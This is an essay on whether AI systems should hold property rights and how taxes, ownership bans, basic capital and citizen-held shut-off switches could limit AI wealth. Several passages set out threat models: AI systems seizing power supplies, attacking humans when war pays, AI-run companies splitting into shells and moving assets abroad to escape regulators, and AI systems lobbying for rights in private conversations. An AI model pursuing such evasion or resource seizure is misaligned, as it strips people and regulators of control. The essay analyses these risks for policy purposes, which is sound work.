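Human labor might stay useful even if AI systems were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. Hiring the accountant saves the lawyer $200, even though she is faster at tax returns. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI system might likewise pay people to maintain its servers if doing the job itself would tie up chips it needed for more valuable work.

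This stops working if people use up whatever the AI system is short of. People can live without chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable system would build fusion reactors instead and end the shortage.

Assadi's version doesn't require people to work. He imagines them living entirely on income from land and companies, while AI systems leave them alone to avoid disrupting the capital markets. His argument therefore applies to a fully automated economy, while Salib and Goldstein's may not. But it relies on a weaker deterrent. An AI system that attacks people loses a trading partner in Salib and Goldstein's game, but in Assadi's economy it loses only the confidence of other owners, and only if they think the same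 could happen to them.

### Property law for AI systems only

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, doubts that other owners would think so. Alaskans work, could fight back, and are much like other Americans. If people produced nothing, AI systems could take their property and still respect the property of every owner who did something useful.

Assadi replies that most AI systems will also become obsolete. Suppose a simple AI system has saved money from its work and expects better models to replace it. If owners could lose their property when they stopped being useful, its savings would be at risk too. Systems like it might stop working for whoever had seized human property, or demand higher pay. Filan suggests that the strongest AI systems could respond by seizing the weaker ones' computers and running copies of themselves there. Assadi answers that the weaker ones could wreck the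 computers first.

Assadi's reply is good against a rule based on usefulness, but much less persuasive against a rule that only AI systems may own property. An obsolete AI system is still an AI system, so it would have little reason to think it would lose its property next. The threat to wreck computers also protects people less, since much of what they own is land, which is hard to destroy.

Close business ties would give people better protection. An AI system that earned its income from human customers would lose them if their property were seized, and one that had lent money to people might never be repaid. But these ties would weaken as people's share of spending fell.

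### What past expropriations suggest

Governments have often seized one group's property without frightening other owners for long. After Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, he found plenty of buyers for it.

The history of Native American land is closer to what Filan describes. In 1823 the US Supreme Court refused to recognise private purchases of land from Native nations, which could sell only to the government. Settlers could buy, sell and inherit the same land once the government had acquired it. By then many Cherokee had taken up settled farming, and they had treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Court ruled in their favour against the state of Georgia, but the army still forced them west in 1838, and thousands died.

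Assadi argues that this expropriation was not clearly in Americans' interest. Under Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, Native nations would have taken up modern farming, needed less land and given up the rest with less harm. Andrew Jackson's government broke treaties, which made other nations less willing to negotiate and later wars more costly. That may be true of the country as a whole, but the settlers who got Cherokee land did not pay most of those costs. Assadi also blames the expropriation on the government's inability to keep settlers out. AI owners as a group might likewise prefer to respect human property and still fail to restrain those who could profit by taking it.

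British India fits his argument better. Some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, but the colonial government relied largely on a land tax, so owners could keep their title and lose much of the income. Powerful AI owners could do the same to people through taxes or fees, without alarming anyone who was exempt.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its people had much simpler technology than the Europeans who arrived around 1800. Colonists killed many of them in a short war and removed most of the survivors, though Aboriginal Tasmanians' descendants still live there. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to conduct it. This is hard to reconcile with the record. In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated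 with Aboriginal groups and persuaded many to leave with promises that the colony did not keep. The case suggests that being able to talk to a much stronger group is not enough to protect a weaker group's property.

Salib and Goldstein mention a case that supports Assadi's argument. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent them money could not recover it, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The harm spread beyond the accused merchants because they were connected to others through credit.

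Assadi concludes that a gradual mixing of people and AI systems would be safer than a sudden meeting with a much stronger AI society. The cases are consistent with that, but the Cherokee had dealt with Americans for decades before losing their land, so gradual contact isn't enough by itself. The most important factor seems to have been whether other owners had reason to see themselves in the victims' position or depended on the victims for business.

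### The case against AI-owned companies

Hoel and Aguirre think that AI systems with legal rights would disempower people even if they never stole anything. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that the purpose of rights is freedom from control. Over several centuries, companies have gained many of the rights of people, including the right to spend money on elections. An AI system that ran a company could use all of these rights at once.

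*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves that company's assets to sister companies and sets up new companies.

If a company were run entirely by AI systems, nobody in it could go to prison, so it would face only a fine or dissolution. Suppose the company can save $10 million by dumping waste, with a one in five chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so the expected gain from breaking the law is $4 million. A human director might still refuse, because she could be jailed. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent if the evidence lay in millions of pages of machine reasoning.

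*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that governments can dissolve companies because they create them. This is true of any one company, but dissolving it would not switch off the AI system behind it or recover assets already moved abroad.

Salib and Goldstein claim that property makes AI systems easier to punish, because an owner has something to lose. But a fine deters an AI owner only if a court can find its assets and knows which companies share an owner. Salib and Goldstein's argument is stronger where courts can do both. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario shows that it would fail if AI systems could create companies faster than officials could trace them.

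Hoel also expects AI systems to use any right they get to argue for more, until they have the same rights as people. He points out that AI systems with the vote could outnumber human voters by copying themselves. Salib and Goldstein don't propose giving them the vote, and they oppose any right to make copies without oversight. Companies have had property rights for centuries and still can't vote in national elections, so gaining one right doesn't necessarily lead to gaining the others. But a company can't argue for its own rights in millions of private conversations, as an AI system could.

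### The price of a stake

An AI system that owns almost nothing would have little to lose in a war with humans. To show why war is wasteful, Salib and Goldstein suppose that it would destroy 20% of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. If AI systems compared only their current holdings with their expected holdings after such a war, they would attack whenever 80% multiplied by their chance of winning exceeded their current share of all resources.

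| AI share of wealth | Attacking pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 80% or more | Attacking never pays |

This is the strongest argument that people would be safe with a small share. If people owned 1% of all wealth, even AI systems that were certain to win a war for it would end up poorer if the war destroyed more than 1%. However, taking that wealth through a new law or a quiet seizure of accounts might destroy almost nothing. The table also shows that ownership restrains AI systems least at the beginning and strongly only when they own a great deal, by which time people have lost most of their share.

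Expected future gains could soften this trade-off. AI systems that owned 1% of wealth but expected to own half within a few decades, or to profit from trade with people, would have more to lose than their present wealth. But they would no longer expect that growth if people planned to stop it.

Assadi also argues that giving AI systems the right to earn wages would reward work on making them share people's goals, because companies would have to build systems that chose to hand their wages over. But a system that gave away everything it earned would own nothing, and so would have no stake in property law. Filan adds that if companies could make a system willing to give up its wages, they could probably make it respect human property directly. Assadi replies that later generations of AI may drift from the first generation's goals, and that property rights would protect people then.

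Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights could increase the danger if an AI system used its wealth to become so strong that people could neither hurt it nor offer it anything. They argue that rights would still be worth granting because, in their model, conflict is practically certain without them, so rights could hardly make it more likely and would at worst delay it. This conclusion depends on the assumption that conflict is otherwise practically certain. If people could build capable AI systems that accepted being switched off, granting property rights would create a rival owner that would not otherwise exist.

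Even if AI owners obeyed every law, people could lose most of their influence. The essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls this "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people keep their rights but their share of wealth and power declines without violence. People would still depend on the AI majority continuing to find property law useful.

People could not easily reverse a decision to give AI systems property rights. By Assadi's reasoning, a government that cancelled those rights would alarm other owners and give AI systems a reason to resist while they still could. A limit that applied from the day AI systems first became owners would carry much less of that risk, because it would take nothing away from them.

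## Which taxes and ownership rules could limit the share?

A yearly tax on AI wealth could keep the AI share below half if its rate were more than half the gap between the growth rates of AI and human wealth, and if people kept all the revenue invested. If people spent the revenue instead, a tax smaller than the gap would only delay an AI majority. While AI systems own almost nothing, laws about who may own property would do more than a tax, because transfers from people matter most at that stage. AI owners could escape many of these measures by splitting their wealth among thousands of companies or moving it to another country.

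### Taxing an AI that owns everything

Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which one AI entity owns all the capital. People earn no wages and live entirely on what the government collects from the AI. Suppose the AI starts the year with $100 of capital:

1. The capital produces output. The model counts whatever capital survives the year as part of output, so the total might be $125.
2. The AI spends some of this on its own goals. People get nothing from that spending, and the government cannot tax it.
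3. The government taxes what remains and gives the revenue to people, who consume it.
4. The AI reinvests the rest.

Because the AI has logarithmic utility, it spends a fixed fraction of its resources, equal to one minus its discount factor, and the tax does not change that fraction. An AI with a discount rate of about 4% has a discount factor of 0.96, so it spends 4% of its $125, or $5, and has $120 left.

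Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more this year leaves less to tax later. If people also have logarithmic utility, the best tax rate is one minus people's own discount factor, or about 4%, regardless of the AI's preferences or how productive its capital is. In the example, this tax gives people $4.80 in the first year and slows the growth of the AI's capital from 20% to 15.2% a year.

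The best tax rate is higher if people care more about keeping their consumption even over time, because they expect to be much richer later and would rather have more now. In Korinek and Lockwood's example of this case, with a 20% return, the best rate is about 11%. People would get $12.70 in the first year, but capital would grow by only 7.3% a year. After about 14 years, the 4% tax would pay them more each year.

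Both rates apply to the capital as well as the income from it, so each tax takes a larger share of the income than its stated rate. The 4% tax takes 24% of the $20 the AI gained during the year. If the AI had gained only $5, the same tax would take 84% of it.

No tax in this model lowers the AI share, which is 100% every year. People could still live well. If the AI owned today's $570 trillion, the 4% tax would pay each person about $3,300 in the first year, and the payment would double roughly every five years. But people would have no savings, land or shares to fall back on if the payments stopped, and the payments depend on the assumption that the AI never hides assets, lobbies for a lower rate or refuses to pay.

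In a comment quoted in *Dos Capital*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on human property rights against superintelligent AI to waving a claim of ownership written in crayon at the sea. A tax protects people even less reliably than property rights do, because an AI can respect property just by leaving people's assets alone, but it has to hand something over every year to pay a tax.

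Korinek and Lockwood suggest building such a tax on today's corporate taxes, which already apply to non-human legal entities. Those taxes would need major changes, because they let firms deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts most of the ordinary return on capital that the new tax would have to cover.

### Adding a tax to the share formula

People in the real world start out owning nearly everything, so a tax could help them keep some of it. Suppose the government taxes AI wealth at a yearly rate τ and uses all the revenue to buy assets for people. Leaving aside transfers, the AI share then changes at this rate:

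ds/dt = gap × s(1 − s) − τ × s

The share levels off where the two terms are equal:

s = 1 − τ ÷ gap

If AI wealth grows ten percentage points a year faster than other wealth and is taxed at 4% a year, the AI share levels off at 60%. At that point, faster growth adds 2.4 percentage points a year to the share and the tax removes the same amount. To keep the share below half, the tax has to be higher than 5%, which is half the growth gap.

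| Yearly tax, all revenue invested for people | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 80% | 96% |
| 4% | 0% | 60% | 92% |
| 11% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

If people consume the revenue, as they do in Korinek and Lockwood's model, the 4% tax only reduces the gap from ten points to six. The AI share still tends to 100%, though it takes 77 years instead of 46 to go from 1% to 50%. If people instead invest half the revenue, the share levels off at 75%.

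The tax's effect depends on how much people save in total. If the government used the revenue to buy shares for its citizens, and they sold the same amount of their own shares to pay for holidays, the effect would be the same as if they had spent the revenue directly.

If people keep transferring wealth to AI systems, taxes would have to be very high to keep the AI share low. It would be much easier to stop the transfers. If people pass 1% of their wealth to AI systems each year, the tax needed to hold the AI share at half rises from 5% to 6%, and the tax needed to hold it at 10% rises from 9% to 18%.

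The government could tax all wealth at 4% and invest the revenue for people, without having to know which owners are AI systems. As a group, people would get back everything they paid, so the AI share would again level off at 60%. But this works only if people save the revenue. If they spent it, the tax would slow the growth of both groups' wealth equally and the gap would stay at ten points.

Current proposals to tax human fortunes give a sense of scale. In autumn 2025 the French parliament debated economist Gabriel Zucman's proposal for a minimum tax of 2% a year on fortunes of at least €100 million, according to Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026). *Billionaire Taxation and Wealth Redistribution* (2025) proposes rates from 0 to 90%. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) points out that most industrial countries that once had annual wealth taxes have repealed them since the 1990s, and argues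 that they raise little money and drive capital away. Norway and Spain have recently expanded theirs. A tax of more than 5% would therefore be far outside recent practice, and a 50-point gap would require one of more than 25%.

### Rules for owners

The measures in the table act on different parts of the formula, so some of them would be useful only at a particular stage.

| Measure | What it changes | Main weakness |
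|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI ownership | Keeps the starting share and legal transfers at zero | AI systems can control wealth that people hold |
| Minimum spending by AI owners | Reduces the gap | AI owners can pay each other |
| Limits on an entity's size or lifetime | Reduce the gap once entities reach the limit | Owners can split their wealth |
| Universal basic capital | Reduces the gap if people cannot sell or spend the capital | Someone must choose the assets |
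| Sovereign wealth fund | Reduces the gap if it reinvests enough | Politicians can spend it |
| Shut-off switches held by citizens | Keep control with people, without changing who owns what | New machines may lack switches |

A ban on ownership by AI systems would be most effective now. It would also have to cover companies that an AI runs and nobody owns, because laws like Idaho's do not clearly apply to them. A stronger rule would require every company and trust to have a human as its ultimate owner or beneficiary.

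*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes how AI systems could get round a ban on owning property by working through human "puppets" or operating illegally. People may also decide against a ban if they accept the argument that AI systems that own property have more reason to respect everyone else's.

If the law lets AI systems own things, legislators could require them to spend. American foundations must already spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell thinks this minimum would be almost meaningless under full automation, when returns may be many times higher. Its effect on the AI share, though, depends on how much people spend. If everyone earned the same return and people spent 4% of their wealth a year, a 5% minimum would stop the AI share from rising, even at a return of 100%. It would fail if people responded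 to higher returns by spending more than the minimum, for example 10% of their wealth when the return is 20%.

The rule would also have to specify who receives the money. Otherwise, an AI-run entity could comply by spending 5% of its wealth on services from another AI-run entity, which would leave the AI share unchanged. Requiring it to pay people would amount to a tax.

A limit on how long an AI-run entity could last would serve the purpose of an estate tax, which an owner that never dies doesn't pay. If entities with 4% of AI wealth reached their limit each year, and their assets passed to people who kept them invested, the AI share would level off at the same point as under a 4% tax whose revenue is invested.

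Taxes on chips or robots are less suited to limiting the share, because they fall on AI capital whoever owns it. A pension fund with shares in a data centre would pay such a tax, but an AI that owned farmland would not. Korinek and Lockwood therefore suggest taxing only the robots that AI systems own. Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI-generated text and images to become less important, because they predict that hardware will be scarce, software will be plentiful and nearly all income will go to hardware owners.

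The AI Futures Project has proposed that governments cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would pay before they built anything, which would make the charge harder to evade. A cap would slow the whole economy, and it would affect the AI share of wealth only if AI owners depended on new machines more than human owners did.

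### Giving people capital

Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual economy" in which AI systems respect human property and both humans and AI systems accumulate capital. The share that AI systems own still tends to 100%, because human work's contribution to production shrinks toward zero. Inequality among people might fall at the same time.

Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake but would not initially change the AI share. If a government took $10 trillion of shares from billionaires and distributed them equally, people as a whole would own as much as before. The AI share might then rise faster, because most people spend more of their wealth than billionaires do. Growiec and colleagues say that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, since otherwise the policy would stop reducing inequality. A ban on selling would also stop people from running down their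 capital.

They count it as an advantage that basic capital grows with the economy, whereas a government has to keep raising a cash payment. But the capital grows only if its owners don't spend all the income. Suppose each person has $100,000 of capital that earns 20% a year. If they receive the full $20,000 each year, their capital never grows, and their share of wealth falls towards zero as AI owners reinvest. If they instead receive 5% of their capital each year and reinvest the rest of the income, the payment starts at $5,000, passes $20,000 after ten years and keeps growing. Their wealth then grows as fast as that of an AI owner that earns the same return, spends 1% of its wealth each year and pays a 4% wealth tax.

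A sovereign wealth fund can follow the same payout rule on everyone's behalf. Norway aims to spend about 3% of its fund each year. Nayebi (2026) notes in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* that Singapore and Abu Dhabi also raise public revenue largely by investing.

Nayebi calculates how productive AI would have to be for the United States to fund universal payments totalling 11% of its output. If the public captured about 15% of the income from AI, AI would have to be roughly five to seven times as productive as today's automation. If the public captured 33%, the requirement would fall to about 3.2 times, and going from there to full nationalisation would lower it by much less. These figures concern income, so a country could meet the target while AI systems came to own most of its wealth.

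Trammell and Ho rank such policies by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy gives the least, followed by a basic income, which only gives people money. With a wealth fund, the state votes as a shareholder on its citizens' behalf, while with basic capital citizens can vote for themselves. A well-run fund might give citizens more influence in practice than basic capital, because it votes as one large owner.

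Alex Imas told Patel that he worries about a population that depends on a government cheque, because everything then depends on who is in power. Basic capital gives people property rights instead, but someone has to choose the assets in their portfolios. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic's shares became worthless and an unknown robotics company took over its markets. A diversified fund would reduce this risk, though it would miss private firms that do not accept outside money.

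At the far end of their ranking, Trammell and Ho consider giving each citizen some valuable equipment with a switch that lets its owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then switch off machines much as workers go on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and could be extremely dangerous if done badly.

Of all these measures, the switches do most to keep the human veto effective, so they would mainly limit AI-*controlled* wealth. New machines would need switches too. If the number of machines rose by 20% a year and the new ones had no switches, only 16% of machines would have them after ten years, even if none of the old ones wore out. For the veto to work, a citizen would also need to understand what her machine was doing and be able to live without its income while it was off.

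### When one owner becomes a thousand companies

Many rules for companies depend on size, so an AI could avoid them by splitting its holdings. Under Zucman's threshold, an AI with €10 billion could put its wealth into 101 entities of €99 million each and owe no tax, unless officials counted the entities together. Splitting would not reduce a flat tax on all wealth.

Claudio Zucca reached a similar conclusion about liability in a November 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Solum. Regulators often require a company to hold some of its own capital to pay for any harm it causes. Zucca argues that this requirement fails for AI entities because creating another one costs almost nothing.

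Suppose each company must hold capital equal to 10% of its yearly sales. A company with sales of $100 million holds $10 million, enough to pay for a $10 million accident. If its owner splits it into 100 equal companies, each holds $100,000. The group has as much capital as before, but if one of the companies causes the same accident, its capital covers only 1% of the victims' loss.

AI entities are also likely to fail together, because many run on the same model. If one defect caused such an accident at all 100 companies, the victims would lose $1 billion and recover $10 million. Insurance would not help much, because it works by pooling losses that rarely happen at the same time. Insurance regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in 200. Zucca warns that such a standard can leave owners with almost no reward for preventing rare, shared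 failures.

He proposes adding up liability across all entities under common control. Developers would also have to pay for harm caused by defects in their models and hold capital to cover it. He calculates that developers would take enough care only if they bore nearly all of the losses that the companies using their models could not pay. He contrasts this with the rule that banks packaging loans for sale must keep at least 5% of the risk.

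Limited liability affects the AI share as well as the victims of accidents. An owner that can leave others to pay for its accidents earns a higher return, which widens the gap. Officials who could trace common control could also enforce size limits and tax thresholds. But copies of one AI might behave alike without a common controller, and Zucca's remedy would then treat them as separate.

### Moving wealth abroad

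Trammell expects full automation to make capital more mobile, for three reasons. Robot factories would not need to be near workers. They might operate at sea or in space, beyond any government's jurisdiction. Owners who cannot move a factory can build the next one elsewhere, which shifts their capital quickly when returns are high. In his example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If she makes all new investments in the other country and earns 5% a year, she needs around a decade to have twice as much there. At a 100% return she needs a year, and at 20% she would need a little over two.

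A tax could eventually fail to limit the AI share even if only a little wealth escapes it. Suppose a 4% tax has held the AI share at 60%, and a tenth of AI wealth, or 6% of all wealth, moves permanently to a country that doesn't tax it. That wealth then grows four percentage points a year faster than everything else, and in about 69 years it makes up half of the world's wealth.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) draws on estimates for human fortunes that imply a 4% wealth tax would reduce declared wealth by about 3% and the number of top wealth-holders by about 8%. This suggests that the losses would be at least as large for AI-run entities, which might not have the homes and families that make people reluctant to leave.

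A country can reduce this problem by taxing sales to its residents instead of taxing the owner or the machines. Wossnig simulates a country that buys its AI from a foreign company, which charges licence fees worth about 13% of the country's output and uses the money to buy shares in local firms.

| Policy | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|
| No tax on the fees | 69% |
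| 15% tax on income from robots | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI sales | 51% |
| 30% tax on the fees as they leave, paid out to residents | 40% |

The sales levy raises the same amount wherever the servers are, but a wealth tax on residents does not apply to the foreign company. People own the company in this simulation, but Growiec and colleagues point out that residents lose the same income whether it goes to foreigners or to an autonomous AI.

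The size of the effect depends heavily on what the owner does with its money. If the owner took all its fees out of the country as goods, it would end up with no local capital, but output would be about 30% lower. A sales levy would also reach less and less if AI owners traded mostly with one another.

Alternatively, countries could agree on a common tax. Trammell sees this as necessary but increasingly difficult. Today a tax haven stays small because it has few workers, so larger countries can punish it easily. In an automated economy, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others and become too strong to punish. He hopes that AI will help governments monitor each other and make binding promises, though he calls this hope tenuous.

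The 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, is a partial precedent. If wealth earns a 5% return, the tax equals only 0.75% of that wealth a year, and the United States has since obtained an exemption for its own multinationals.

Albrecht objects that owners of capital could avoid even a worldwide tax by no longer saving. Firms would then have fewer machines, and workers would earn less, which is a serious drawback while wages still matter. But AI systems that spent their wealth instead of saving it would also end up with a smaller share, so the tax would still serve its purpose. A perfectly patient AI, however, would keep saving as long as it earned anything after tax.

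Public ownership needs less international agreement than a tax does, because a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves. Trammell and Ho count this as an advantage of wealth funds and basic capital over a basic income. Public ownership would not work for an AI-run entity with no owners, because there would be no shares for a fund to buy.
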